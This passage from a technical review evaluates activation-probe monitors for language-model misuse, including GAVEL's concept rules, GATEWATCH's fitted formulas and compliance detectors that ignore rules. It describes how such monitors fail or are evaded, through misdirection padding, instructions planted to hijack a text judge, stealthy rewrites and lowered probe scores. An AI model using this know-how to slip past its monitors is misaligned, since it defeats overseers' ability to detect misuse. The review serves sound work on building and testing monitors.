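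Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, tested far more rules, 77 in all, on three datasets of photographs and videos. They looked for scenes that break a rule, such as a video of a baby with no adult watching, rather than disagreement between a model's concepts and its output. One of their baselines works much like the monitors in this section. It takes a probability for each concept from a trained network and combines these probabilities with fixed formulas that treat the concepts as independent.

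This baseline's average AUC was 0.9995 on simple computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, 0.82 on photographs, 0.75 on videos of colliding objects and 0.49, no better than guessing, on everyday videos. A small network trained to evaluate each rule did better on photographs (0.90), collision videos (0.83) and everyday videos (0.72). The paper attributes the baseline's weakness to the assumption of independence. But the concept readings on the everyday videos were also very poor, with an average precision of 0.057, so the formulas had unreliable inputs.

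A picture can violate some of the rules without any error. One rule requires every picture with tableware to contain a bottle, so an ordinary photograph of a plate and a fork violates it.

### Two offline relatives

Other researchers have combined probes with fuzzy logic to study models rather than to raise alarms at run time. In *Probing LLMs for logical reasoning*, Manigrasso, Schouten and colleagues (2024) introduced Logic Tensor Probes for language models. They trained small probes on the activations of BERT and OpenLLaMA to recognise simple facts in sentences, such as "Gordon is a German Shepherd". They then tested whether the probes' outputs also made combined statements true, such as "Gordon is a German Shepherd and Gordon lives in a domestic environment". On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined statements scored 0.73 to 0.74 on OpenLLaMA and 0.58 to 0.66 on BERT, compared with 0.00 for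 probes trained with shuffled labels.

The same method gives much less clear results for IF-THEN rules. Rules linking a situation a sentence mentions to one it implies scored 0.96, but probes trained on shuffled labels or random numbers reached 0.89 to 0.94. Random guessing gives 0.75, because an IF-THEN rule is true in three of the four rows of its truth table. The authors also caution that a high score does not prove that the model reasons, because it may simply recall a stored association.

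Wagner and Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, applied the idea to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They trained linear probes for concepts such as stripes and the horse family, using 150 positive and 150 negative images for each concept. The rule "if an animal is horse-like and striped, the network classifies it as a zebra" scored 0.98 over 3,000 images. As with the body-part rule, images without a striped, horse-like animal satisfy it automatically, so the score is informative only if enough of the 3,000 images contain one.

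Wagner and Garcez also used a rule to change the network. GoogLeNet classified a quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with brown stripes, as a zebra. They added the rule that a striped, horse-like animal that is not black and white is not a zebra. Five rounds of further training raised the rule's score from 0.09 to 0.94. The network's zebra score for the quagga fell to 0.08, while the reading for "horse-like and striped" was still 0.97. The 0.94 mainly shows that the training succeeded. It is weaker evidence about how the network works than the same score from a network not trained to satisfy the rule.

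## Rules that forbid combinations of concepts in language models

The body-part rule detects when a network's internal concepts conflict with its output, which means one of them must be wrong. A language model that helps with a scam may show no such conflict, because when it writes a threat, its activations also register a threat. GAVEL, the system that Rozenfeld and colleagues published in January 2026, therefore checks for forbidden combinations of concepts. Each rule names concepts that are mostly acceptable on their own, such as threats and taxation, and fires when they occur together.

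### From example texts to 23 readings

GAVEL's vocabulary has 23 concepts, called cognitive elements. Seven are instructions to the user (buy, click, download, go somewhere, grant access, provide information and send something), and three are tasks (creating content, building trust and writing database queries). Six are behaviours, such as threatening or posing as a human, and seven are topics, such as taxation, elections and payment methods.

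GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote 300 short texts for each concept. Running such texts through the monitored model on their own produced activations that were often only weakly related to the concept. GAVEL got better results by putting each text in a prompt. For the threat concept, the prompt is "Think about making threats while revising the following", followed by the text, and GAVEL records the activations on the tokens that the model generates in reply. Because every training prompt names the concept, which prompts in actual use will rarely do, a detector could learn to respond to the instruction alone. The test dialogues contain no such instruction, so good results on them are evidence that the detector learned more than that.

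Each training example is labelled with exactly one concept. "You will regret this unless you pay me" is labelled as a threat and as the absence of the other 22 concepts, whatever else it may contain. This keeps the vocabulary modular, since anyone can add a concept without relabelling the old data, and it avoids having to collect examples of every combination. But it also trains the detector to treat the concepts as mutually exclusive, while the rules depend on detecting them together. In response, the paper reports that several concepts exceeded their thresholds on the same token in 54% of the test dialogues. This shows that the detector can report several concepts at once, but not whether those readings were right.

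The activations come from the attention part of each layer, which gathers information from earlier tokens. For Mistral-7B, the model in the main experiments, GAVEL joins the attention outputs of layers 13 to 26 into one list per token. Rozenfeld and colleagues also tried the other main part of each layer, the feed-forward network, and average recall fell from 95.5% to 82.3%. More than half of that drop came from one category, racist content, where recall fell from 100% to 31%.

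A single small recurrent network reads the tokens in order, carrying a memory forward, and turns these lists into 23 scores between 0 and 1. The concept probes in GAVEL are therefore neither linear nor separate. GAVEL sets the thresholds on held-out dialogues, and every concept whose score passes its threshold enters the conversation-wide record described earlier.

### The nine rules

The rules are Boolean formulas over this record:

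| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Phishing | creating content AND (click OR provide OR personal information) |
| SQL injection (an attack on databases) | writing a database query AND incorrect query syntax |
| Reinforcing delusions | conspiratorial AND (emotional engagement OR posing as human OR sycophantic) |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | creating content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threat OR hate speech) |
| Election propaganda | creating content AND electoral politics |
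| Racist content | creating content AND ethnoracial identity AND (threat OR hate speech) |
| Tax scam | threat AND taxation |
| Romance scam | emotional engagement AND (any instruction OR payment methods) AND (building trust OR posing as human) |
| E-commerce scam | personal information AND payment methods AND any instruction |

Phishing means luring people into revealing information or clicking a malicious link. Suppose a user first asks for advice on subject lines, then has the model draft an email from a bank's security team, and finally asks for a closing line. The model supplies "Click the link below and confirm your account number." With invented scores and a threshold of 0.5 for every concept, the highest readings in each reply might be:

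| Reply | Creating content | Click | Provide | Personal information | Rule so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on subject lines | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | false |
| Body of the email | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 | false |
| Closing line | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.66 | true |

After the second reply, the record contains only "creating content", so the AND is false. The closing line adds the other three concepts. "Creating content" now scores only 0.38, but the record still contains it from the previous reply, so the rule fires. If the user moves on to recipes, the rule stays true as long as the window covers the email.

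A gym's newsletter ending in "Click here to book a class" would set off the same alarm, because the formula has no atom for deception or for impersonating a bank. Rozenfeld and colleagues advise starting from one concrete misuse and choosing a few concepts that capture it, because very narrow concepts make rules unwieldy and very broad ones bring back the false alarms. Several of their other rules are still broad enough to match ordinary business. A neutral guide to postal voting satisfies the election rule, and an honest shop assistant asking for an address and a card number satisfies the e-commerce rule.

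GAVEL allows the NOT operator, but none of the nine rules uses it. Extra concepts in the record can therefore trigger a rule but cannot stop a rule from triggering.

### Results on the test dialogues

GPT-4.1 also wrote the test data, and the newer GPT-5 checked it. Each category has 150 misuse dialogues, including 50 reserved for choosing thresholds, and 500 harmless dialogues on closely related subjects. For racist content, for example, the harmless dialogues include questions about the history and culture of ethnic groups. The dialogues have 7 to 18 exchanges because some scams take that long to develop.

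The main comparison is with a classifier trained on the same kind of activations to recognise the nine misuse categories directly, without concepts or rules. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: misuse dialogues caught and harmless dialogues left alone. The averages come from the conference slides of Rozenfeld and colleagues:

| Method | AUC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
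| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Plain activation classifier | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard 4, Meta's moderation model | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

More than half of the plain classifier's false positive rate comes from phishing, where it flagged 35% of the harmless dialogues. It did better than GAVEL on SQL injection and on tax scams, where its balanced accuracy was 0.99 against GAVEL's 0.92. The false alarms arose partly because the classifier was trained on 9,000 misuse dialogues and no harmless ones. The natural comparison for a rule would be a classifier also trained on harmless dialogues about the same subjects, so that it could learn the difference. One baseline, Legilimens, trained on 9,000 harmless dialogues and still flagged 70% of the closely related harmless ones. However, it ran on a different model, and it flagged none of the ordinary conversations described next, which suggests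 that its harmless training examples were also ordinary conversations.

On those ordinary conversations, the plain classifier did better than GAVEL, reversing their order. Both were tested on 1,000 harmless conversations from two public collections, UltraChat and DialogueSum. GAVEL's false positive rate was 0.088 on UltraChat and 0.008 on DialogueSum, compared with 0.03 and 0.00 for the classifier. At GAVEL's UltraChat rate, an operator with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would get 8,800 false alarms a day.

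Part of the rise from nearly 0 to 8.8% may come from running nine rules at once, if an alarm from any of them counted. But the nine reported rates add up to only about 4%, or at most 8% allowing for rounding. The rest probably comes from the text itself. Many ordinary chatbot requests are to write something, so "creating content" will often be in the record already, and the phishing and election rules then need only one more concept to raise an alarm.

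The reported false positive rates are also inconsistent. For e-commerce scams, the rate is 0.00 in the main results, 0.04 in the comparison with GPT-4, and 0.14 in the experiment on attention outputs, for the method labelled as the paper's own. On 500 dialogues, 0.00 means at most two false alarms and 0.14 means 70. The rates for racist content vary too, at 0.00, 0.02 and 0.09. Rozenfeld and colleagues do not explain this. Separate training runs seem a likelier cause than different thresholds, because recall on e-commerce scams is about 0.90 in all three places, and a stricter threshold would normally have lowered it. If so, anyone who trains GAVEL on a new model should expect false alarm rates to vary by this much, and should measure them before relying on a rule.

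The monitor is certainly cheap. Mistral-7B took 31.8 milliseconds per token without GAVEL, and the monitor added 0.21, a delay of under 1%.

### Comparison with a judge that reads the text

Rozenfeld and colleagues also gave the dialogues to GPT-4, together with the definitions behind the rules. They then tried three ways of hiding misuse. Misdirection mixes the harmful text with a lot of harmless text. Goal hijacking plants instructions telling the judge to ignore its task. In the evasion test, a language model rewrites the conversation to be stealthier. Average recall over the nine categories was:

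| Test | GAVEL | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misuse dialogues | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Misdirection | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Goal hijacking | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Evasion | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The authors conclude that activations reveal what a model is doing even when the text is disguised. The misdirection results have a simpler explanation. The record keeps every concept that has appeared, and no rule contains a NOT, so harmless padding is unlikely to switch an alarm off. The same design makes long harmless conversations more likely to trigger an alarm, but the authors report only recall for these tests, which doesn't measure false alarms. GPT-4 is also a weak baseline for 2026. A current model might resist planted instructions much better, and the authors already had access to GPT-5, which they used to check their data.

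Rewriting the scams to evade detection did lower the tax-scam rule's recall, from 0.86 to 0.71. GPT-4 caught 91% of the rewritten scams when given the definitions and all of them without the definitions. The rewritten scams may have dropped the open threat that the rule depends on.

In the election category, GPT-4 flagged 30% of the harmless dialogues when it had the definitions and none when it judged without them. GAVEL, with the formula "creating content AND electoral politics", flagged 1%. GPT-4 may have misapplied the definition. But the rule covers any content about elections, so perhaps 30% of those dialogues do satisfy it, and GAVEL's probes failed to detect "creating content" in most of them. GAVEL's low false positive rate would then result from missing violations of its own rule. The test can't show which explanation is right, because the dialogues were labelled only for misuse,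 not for whether they broke the rule.

### Synthetic dialogues as evidence

These results show that GAVEL detects more than a dialogue's topic. The harmless dialogues share their subjects with the misuse ones, so a detector that only recognised topics would flag many of them, as the plain classifier did with phishing. The concepts, learned from English texts, also carry over to other languages. On four categories translated into Spanish and Mandarin, GAVEL's recall was between 0.86 and 0.98, with at most 2% false positives. The method also worked on three further models, although each needed its own newly trained detector.

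The test can't provide an error rate for real use. GPT-4.1 wrote the texts that trained the concept probes, as well as the misuse dialogues and the harmless dialogues. Its threats in the test dialogues presumably sound like its threats in the training set, but a scammer using another model may produce threats that sound different. The same people also defined the nine kinds of misuse, wrote rules to match, and had dialogues generated to illustrate them, so any scam they did not think of is missing from both the rules and the dialogues.

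Another limitation is that GPT-4.1 wrote both sides of each dialogue, so Mistral-7B apparently only read the scammer's lines. For a monitor meant to catch a model making threats, activations from a model reading them are a proxy.

A companion tool uses language-model agents to write the concepts, rules and training texts from a plain description. On samples from three existing safety benchmarks, the monitors it built had a recall of 0.97 for political risk, 0.91 and 0.98 for two kinds of hate speech, and 0.76 for phishing. The paper gives no false positive rates for these tests, so the recall figures are hard to interpret.

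### GATEWATCH: rules fitted to data

GATEWATCH, which Spanioli and David presented in November 2026, also produces a short Boolean formula. It finds the formula by searching for one that predicts the labels on a set of examples, rather than having a person write it.

The atoms are the yes-or-no records of sparse autoencoder features described earlier: whether a feature fired on the last token, on any token, or at least twice. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers with about 16,000 features each, which makes roughly two million candidate atoms. GATEWATCH ranks them by how differently they behave on the two classes,

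r = | P(atom true, given a positive example) − P(atom true, given a negative example) |,

and keeps the top few. For example, an atom that is true for 60% of spam messages and 15% of other messages has r = 0.45. Because each atom gets its rank separately, the method can overlook a pair that is informative only in combination.

The system then builds candidate formulas in three ways, under a limit of five or ten logic gates, where a gate is one two-input operation such as AND:

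- *Compile* starts from a linear classifier over the atoms, rounds its weights to whole numbers, and converts it into an equivalent circuit with software that engineers use to design chips. Suppose the classifier says yes when 2a + 2b − 4c − 1 is at least 0, where each letter is 1 if the atom is true and 0 if not. This is the same function as (a OR b) AND NOT c. Real classifiers give far larger circuits, averaging 6,157 gates in one setting, so the program then removes the gates that matter least for accuracy.
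- *Search* tries out many formulas directly, favouring short and accurate ones.
- *Train* starts with a network in which every gate is an adjustable mixture of all 16 possible two-input operations. After ordinary gradient training, it keeps the strongest operation at each gate.

GATEWATCH picks the formula that does best on 100 validation examples.

Spanioli and David tested it on 24 yes-or-no tasks, including spam, toxicity, clickbait, grammar and whether one sentence follows from another. With at most five gates, Search averaged 80.49% accuracy and used an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 gates.

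| Classifier | Layers and tokens it reads | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GATEWATCH (Search, up to 5 gates) | all 42 layers, all tokens | 80.49% |
| The same, with restricted access | layer 20, last token | 74.02% |
| Probe on all 16,000 features | layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| Linear probe on raw activations | layer 20, last token | 83.76% |
| Best of five probes on raw activations | layer 20, last token | 83.84% |

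The short formula is 1.17 percentage points behind the full feature probe, a gap that is not statistically significant over 24 tasks. But the formula had access to far more of the model, and with the same access it trails by 7.64 points. The most accurate classifiers are ones that people can't read. An ordinary linear probe beats the formula by more than three points while using only a single layer and token.

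The loss in accuracy comes from keeping only about four yes-or-no facts about each text, and the logic itself doesn't seem to cause it. Conventional classifiers, including a small neural network, scored between 80.39% and 80.61% when given the features chosen by Search.

The formulas beat the full feature probe by an average of 2.57 points on 13 tasks that depend on which concepts a text contains, such as spam and sentiment detection. They lost by 5.58 points on 11 tasks about how parts of a text relate to each other, such as whether two questions mean the same thing. GAVEL's rules have the same weakness in principle, since AND only checks that the threat and the tax are both present, not how they are related.

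One of GATEWATCH's ten wins or ties against the full probe means little. In the task of recognising AI-generated text, the formula's accuracy is 98.84%, but 98.8% of the test examples belong to one class, so a program that always chose that class would do as well.

### Written rules and fitted rules

Both systems produce one-line formulas, but the formulas play different roles. Whoever wrote the rule "threat AND taxation" first decided what to forbid and then looked for a way to detect it. In GATEWATCH, the labels set what is forbidden, and the formula summarises which features happened to predict those labels. The formula describes a detector, so the policy has to be stated somewhere else.

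One fitted rule sorts office support tickets between IT and human resources. It joins two features with a single OR, and one feature is automatically described as "instances of employment discrimination and related legal terms". That feature may help identify human resources tickets, but no company would define them that way. A stranger rule identifies grammatical sentences with 80% accuracy using three features, two of which supposedly represent financial or scientific results and legal terms. Spanioli and David warn that these automatic descriptions are sometimes wrong. Reading a fitted rule can help with debugging by exposing shortcuts in the training data, but an auditor can't tell from reading it whether it forbids the right things.

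The difference also affects what counts as a false alarm. With a written rule, an overseer can check whether the model broke the rule before asking whether any harm was involved. When a fitted formula raises an alarm, the overseer can only judge it against the label a person would have given.

An operator can also deliberately change what a written rule covers, for example by adding "AND NOT fiction" to exempt crime novels. In a formula fitted to data, the same clause would mean only that fiction was rarer among the positive examples. Trained detectors that receive their policy as text do not reliably offer this control either. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports rule blindness in every detector tested.

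People make mistakes when they write rules. Rozenfeld and colleagues give the phishing rule twice, once as a formula and once in a readable syntax meant for practitioners. The formula contains the instruction to provide information, but the readable version has "grant", which in their vocabulary is a separate concept for giving permissions or access. Anyone who compares the two versions can notice the mismatch and ask which concept was intended.

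SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) reports that GAVEL was presented at the Black Hat security conference with the aim of creating an open collection of concepts and rules for organisations to share, like those for Snort and YARA, two tools that detect attacks and malicious files. The text of the rules and the training examples can be shared in this way because they work with any model. However, each organisation that adopts "threat AND taxation" has to train its own probes, so the same rule will have different error rates on different models, whereas a YARA rule that searches for a string of bytes finds the same string on every computer.

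## Whether a probe reads the concept it is named after

An organisation that trains its own threat probe can call it "threat", but the training examples determine what it detects. Ideally it responds when the model makes a threat. It may instead respond to threats as a topic, to alarming words, or to something else that the threats in the training set had in common, such as a demand with a deadline. A few short texts can tell these four kinds of probe apart:

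| Text | Threat being made | Topic of threats | Alarming words | Demand with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay by five o'clock or officers will arrest you" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Scammers often tell victims that officers will arrest them" | no | yes | yes | no |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | no | no | yes | no |
| "Please return the form by five o'clock" | no | no | no | yes |

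All four kinds of probe score high on the scam message, so an operator can't tell from a high score there which kind they have.

The warning about scammers matters most for the tax-scam rule. A model that explains tax scams to a worried pensioner has to mention both tax and threats. In GAVEL's vocabulary "taxation" is a topic, so its probe ought to fire on the explanation. "Threaten" is a behaviour of the model, and the rule relies on it alone to separate the explanation from the scam. GAVEL's training does not target that difference directly. Its positive examples come from a model revising threatening sentences on request, which is arguably closer to handling a threat than to making one. GAVEL raises few false alarms on harmless tax dialogues, but this does not show whether the probe separates making a threat from describing one. Testing that requires harmless dialogues that quote threats.

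Another test by Rozenfeld and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. A model slips self-promotion into medical advice, and GAVEL catches 73% of cases, compared with 24% for GPT-4. GAVEL detects these cases by checking for "building trust" together with healthcare. An honest chatbot that reassures a patient would show both, so GAVEL may not be detecting a hidden intent, although the paper presents the result that way.

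### Words and phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what probes for harmful requests respond to. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, using the model's activations at the last token. On held-out prompts from the same two collections, the probes were over 98% accurate. But a naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases scored above 95% in most of the same tests.

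The researchers then had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, so they had evidently learned the form of a harmful request. They also relied on vocabulary, and flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as the one about killing a Python process.

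The harmful and harmless prompts in these training sets came from separate collections, which made shortcuts easy to learn. The results therefore do not show that activations lack information about harm. An engineer could remove this shortcut by adding the bread prompts as negative examples, but the probe might then learn another. GAVEL's probes still worked on dialogues translated into Mandarin, so they cannot depend only on English words. They could still be detecting the topic, though, because translation preserves it.

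Spanioli and David write that GATEWATCH's readable rules reveal shortcuts in datasets, but they do not name any shortcuts. Some of their published rules seem likely to rely on them, including the grammar rule that uses features for finance and legal terms. Another rule is meant to tell whether a sentence answers a question. Its five features supposedly represent technical processes, intellectual property, social activism, crisis terminology and punctuation, none of which concerns the relation between a question and an answer.

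These could be real shortcuts or just wrong descriptions of the features, and reading the rule is not enough to tell which. To find out, someone would have to change a sentence's financial vocabulary while keeping its grammar, and see whether the verdict changes.

### Detectors that ignore the written rule

A detector can also respond to a general impression of wrongdoing. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Lexsi Labs, August 2026) examines detectors that companies might use to check a case against a written regulation. Its main dataset, OmniCompliance, pairs rules with scenarios in 20 domains, including data protection, finance and platform policies. The researchers removed a field that stated the outcome, because entries such as "fined EUR 725,000 for privacy violations" give away the answer.

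Their own probe is simple. Let ā₊ be the average activations for compliant cases and ā₋ the average for violations. The probe's direction and its score for a new case with activations a are

d = (ā₊ − ā₋) / ‖ā₊ − ā₋‖ and score = a · d.

A higher score means the case looks more compliant. The researchers changed or removed the rule, fitted the probe again each time, and measured how well it separated the two classes:

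| Text given to the probe | Mean AUC over 20 domains |
|---|---|
| Scenario with the correct rule | 0.952 |
| Scenario with no rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with rules shuffled among cases | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from another domain | 0.955 |
| Correct rule with no scenario | 0.563 |

Deleting the rule caused no significant drop in any of the 20 domains. On four larger models, at most two domains showed a drop, and the effects were tiny.

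The probe seems to respond largely to how bad a scenario sounds. A direction fitted only to separate positive from negative film reviews reached an AUC of 0.914 on the same cases. Random directions averaged 0.714 instead of the usual 0.5, because the procedure tries every layer and keeps the best one. But the activations contain more than surface cues. After the researchers statistically removed the effects of vocabulary, sentiment, length and word variety, the probe scored 0.771, against 0.587 for random directions.

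There is an obvious objection to the deletion test. If the scenario already gives away the answer, a detector has no need for the rule, even if it could apply one. This turned out to be a common problem with public benchmarks. On four of the seven that the researchers checked, simple word-count classifiers did so well that the probe had no clear advantage:

| Benchmark | Word counts, AUC | Probe, AUC |
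|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 |
| SafePyramid | at least 0.90 | 0.871 |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 |

OmniCompliance is on the list because the probe significantly beat the best simple baseline in only 11 of the 20 domains, although its average was higher. The researchers had set the minimum at 12 in advance. On SafePyramid, the words of the rule alone predicted the answer, while the conversation alone was no better than guessing. Although experts labeled AIReg-Bench, the style of its documents still predicted the answer. A high score on any of these benchmarks is poor evidence that a detector applies the rule.

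### Two rules crossed with two scenarios

To close this loophole, the researchers built 200 sets of four cases, each crossing two rules with two scenarios. In one set, a bank may use simplified checks on dormant accounts below certain limits. The two rules swap the limits for retail and institutional accounts, and the account in each scenario holds $2,500:

| Rule | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
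|---|---|---|
| Retail limit $1,000, institutional limit $5,000 | violation | compliant |
| Retail limit $5,000, institutional limit $1,000 | compliant | violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each answer, so neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the answer. Random guessing gets all four cases right 6.25% of the time.

The original probe had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.54, depending on the model. Training new probes on these cases raised it to 0.670 at best, with all four answers right in 11% of sets. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard never receive the rule, so they inevitably scored near 0.5 too. Latent Policy Guard (LPG), which does receive it, reached only 0.535. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.507 when it had to answer in one token. When it could reason step by step, it scored 0.849 and got all four answers right in about three-quarters of 40 sampled sets, so the task is solvable.

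A detector can score near chance without ignoring the rule, because it might take in the limits but fail to look up the right one or compare the numbers. The researchers' removal test with LPG avoids this problem, because deleting the rule leaves nothing to compare. They took 182 violations that LPG had flagged and deleted the rule each one broke. LPG stopped flagging 44.5% of them but still flagged the rest, so it is partly sensitive to whether a rule is present. When they instead replaced the rule with one that permitted the conduct, only 7.1% of verdicts changed. LPG correctly identified the relevant rule's place in the list more than 90% of the time, so it can evidently locate the right rule without applying it.

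In October 2026 the same group published a follow-up, *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), which tested five language models that give compliance verdicts directly. On OmniCompliance, deleting the rule changed 5.3% of verdicts, changing "must" to "must not" changed 7.0%, and substituting a rule from another domain changed 8.2%. The four general-purpose models were right on 90% to 92% of the original cases, so they mostly reached correct verdicts without needing the rule. The changes to the rule also moved the August probe's score by only 13% to 23% of its average size.

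Substituting another rule changed the models' verdicts much more often in the few cases where deleting the rule turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Each general-purpose model had 94 to 187 such cases, and substitution changed 73% to 100% of the verdicts. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that models do track the rule when the answer depends on it. However, some of the increase follows from how the cases were selected, because substitution also removes the correct rule and so tends to change any verdict that deletion changes.

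Two other facts suggest that rule blindness is a matter of degree. The prompts cut off each rule after 300 characters, so some may have left out the decisive clause. The largest model also changed its verdict in 31.8% of tests on a dataset of contract excerpts, where statement and document are more tightly linked, compared with 8.1% on OmniCompliance.

### Keeping the rule outside the probe

Neither study tested GAVEL or any other monitor that combines named concepts with an explicit formula. Editing the formula in such a monitor directly changes when it raises an alarm, so the rule cannot go unused in the same way.

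An explicit formula could even solve the bank example. The first version of the rule is broken when

(retail AND above $1,000) OR (institutional AND above $5,000),

and swapping the two amounts gives the second version. For a balance of $2,500, "above $1,000" is true and "above $5,000" is false, so the two formulas give the right answer in all four cases. But this assumes correct values for the atoms. Whether a probe can tell a balance of $900 from one of $1,100 is a separate question, and writing a better formula does not answer it.

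The same problem can arise when the probes used as a rule's atoms don't distinguish between concepts. The August researchers fitted a separate probe for each of their 20 regulatory domains, and on the smallest model the 20 directions were largely the same. One direction fitted to all domains together scored 0.953, compared with 0.952 for the separate ones. An operator who used two of these probes as "data-protection violation" and "health-privacy violation" would mostly be measuring the same thing twice. Replacing one atom with the other in a rule would hardly change the alarms, even though the written policy would be different.

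Some overlap was likely here because all 20 probes learned to separate compliant cases from violations. GAVEL discourages such overlap by labelling each example with a single concept. An operator can check whether this worked for closely related concepts, such as threats and hate speech, by replacing one with the other in a rule and counting how many alarms change on texts that contain only one of them. If almost none change, at least one probe has the wrong name.

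### Why a satisfied rule does not confirm its atoms

GAVEL's rules for racist and anti-LGBTQ content both contain "threat OR hate speech". If someone swapped the names of the threat and hate speech probes, both rules would still give the same verdicts. Researchers have studied a related problem, called reasoning shortcuts, in systems that combine neural networks with logic, where a network satisfies every logical constraint but assigns the wrong concepts.

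Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an example with digits. A network has four outputs, n₀ to n₃, which should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training constraints require only that

n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3.

If each output must stand for a different digit, one pair has to be 0 and 3 and the other 1 and 2. Either pair can go with either equation, and the digits in each pair can go in either order, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments. All eight satisfy the constraints, but only one is correct. Fixing n₁ as 1 leaves two assignments. (The paper gives four, which is the count if outputs may share a digit.) Fixing n₀ as 0 as well leaves only the correct one.

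The body-part rule for vision models is even more symmetric. It joins five probes with OR, so their names could be assigned in any of 120 ways without changing a verdict. Confusing an arm with a leg therefore doesn't affect this rule, but it would matter if an engineer reused the arm probe in another rule or relied on its name to explain an alarm.

Takemura and colleagues study constraints that shape concepts during training, whereas GAVEL and the body-part monitor trained their probes on examples labelled for each concept, which makes accidental swaps much less likely. At run time, however, a satisfied rule is still compatible with many wrong readings. For example, a threat probe that never fires will satisfy "NOT (threat AND taxation)" in every conversation, including every scam.

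Correct alarms are only slightly better evidence about the atoms. If every scam in a test set contained a threat, alarming words and a demand with a deadline, and the harmless dialogues contained none of these, all four kinds of threat probe in the opening table would produce the same correct alarms. GAVEL's AUC of 0.99 is therefore better evidence that its rules separate those two sets of dialogues than that each of its 23 probes reads the concept it is named after.

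The remedy is to check directly whether each probe reads the concept it is named after. Takemura and colleagues prove that a few concept labels can be enough to identify the intended assignment, though in the worst case every ambiguous concept may need a label. For a threat probe, this means labelling texts by whether the model makes a threat, including threats that lack the usual vocabulary and texts that use it without making a threat.

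### When the text changes

Even a probe that passes such a test may fail on other kinds of text. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, then tested them on two new harmful collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes scored at least 98.8% on the original collections, but classified only between 0% and 43% of the new prompts as harmful.

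The paper's own figures are evidence against a badly placed threshold as the cause of misses on this scale. When trained on one of the two training collections, probes on six of the seven models flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a new collection, than of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. On Llama-3.1-70B, for example, the probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts and 0.5% of the harmful ones. This could not happen at any threshold if the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones.

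The 2026 audit found a smaller decline when the new text was similar to the training data. Probes fitted to ten of the 11 collections and tested on the remaining one had a mean AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.849 for probes fitted to the same collection as the test. A word-count classifier also scored 0.728. Probes failed to transfer between broader families. Those fitted only to compliance cases averaged 0.552 on safety datasets, and those fitted only to safety datasets averaged 0.476 on compliance cases. On questions about financial regulation, the score was 0.294, so the probe mostly ranked the cases backwards. Thresholds transferred poorly even where the ranking remained accurate.

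Switching to a classifier that reads the text may not avoid the problem. Kramár and colleagues tested probes and language-model classifiers for detecting cyber misuse and concluded that robustness to such shifts "remains a difficult problem" for both. Some shifts are harder than others. GAVEL performed well on translated text but raised far more false alarms on UltraChat's ordinary conversations.

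Models and users can also sometimes lower a probe's score without stopping the behaviour it is meant to detect. Rozenfeld and colleagues and *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* both acknowledge this weakness.

Reusing a probe in a new rule can also shift the kind of text it is applied to. If an operator takes a threat probe that worked well in the tax-scam rule and adds it to a rule about domestic abuse or computer games, the language may be very different, and the earlier test results may not apply.

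## What the choice of fuzzy connective assumes

Even if every probe measures the right concept, the monitor has to combine the scores. If every score is exactly 0 or 1, all standard fuzzy versions of AND, OR and IF-THEN give the same answer as two-valued logic. For scores in between, the versions give different answers, and the right version depends on what a score such as 0.60 means.

### How threatening, or how likely a threat

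A threat score of 0.60 could be a degree of truth. "Pay soon, or this could get unpleasant" is somewhat threatening, and even a reader who knew everything about the message might call "this is a threat" only partly true. The score could also be a probability, in which case the message either is a threat or isn't, and there is a 60% chance that it is.

Dubois and Prade (1994) argue in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?* that truth values and probabilities follow different laws. The truth value of a compound statement can be determined by the truth values of its parts alone, but for some connectives, the probability of a compound yes-or-no statement can't be determined by the probabilities of its parts alone.

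The probability of "A AND B" cannot be computed from the probabilities of A and B alone, as an example from *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, 1994), an article printed with replies from its critics, shows. A plane has crashed, and nobody knows whether a certain passenger survived. "Alive" and "dead" each have probability 0.5. The probability of "alive AND dead" is 0, but the probability of "alive AND alive" is 0.5. The inputs to AND are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so no formula that uses only those two numbers can give both answers.

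Probe scores are usually closer to probabilities than to fuzzy truth values, because the training labels are yes or no. If 60 of 100 texts with the same activations carry the label "threat", the cross-entropy penalty is lowest at a score of 0.60. Rozenfeld and colleagues accordingly call GAVEL's scores probabilities. Schwalbe and colleagues treat probe scores as fuzzy truth values, but also calibrate them as probabilities, so that they match how often the probe is right.

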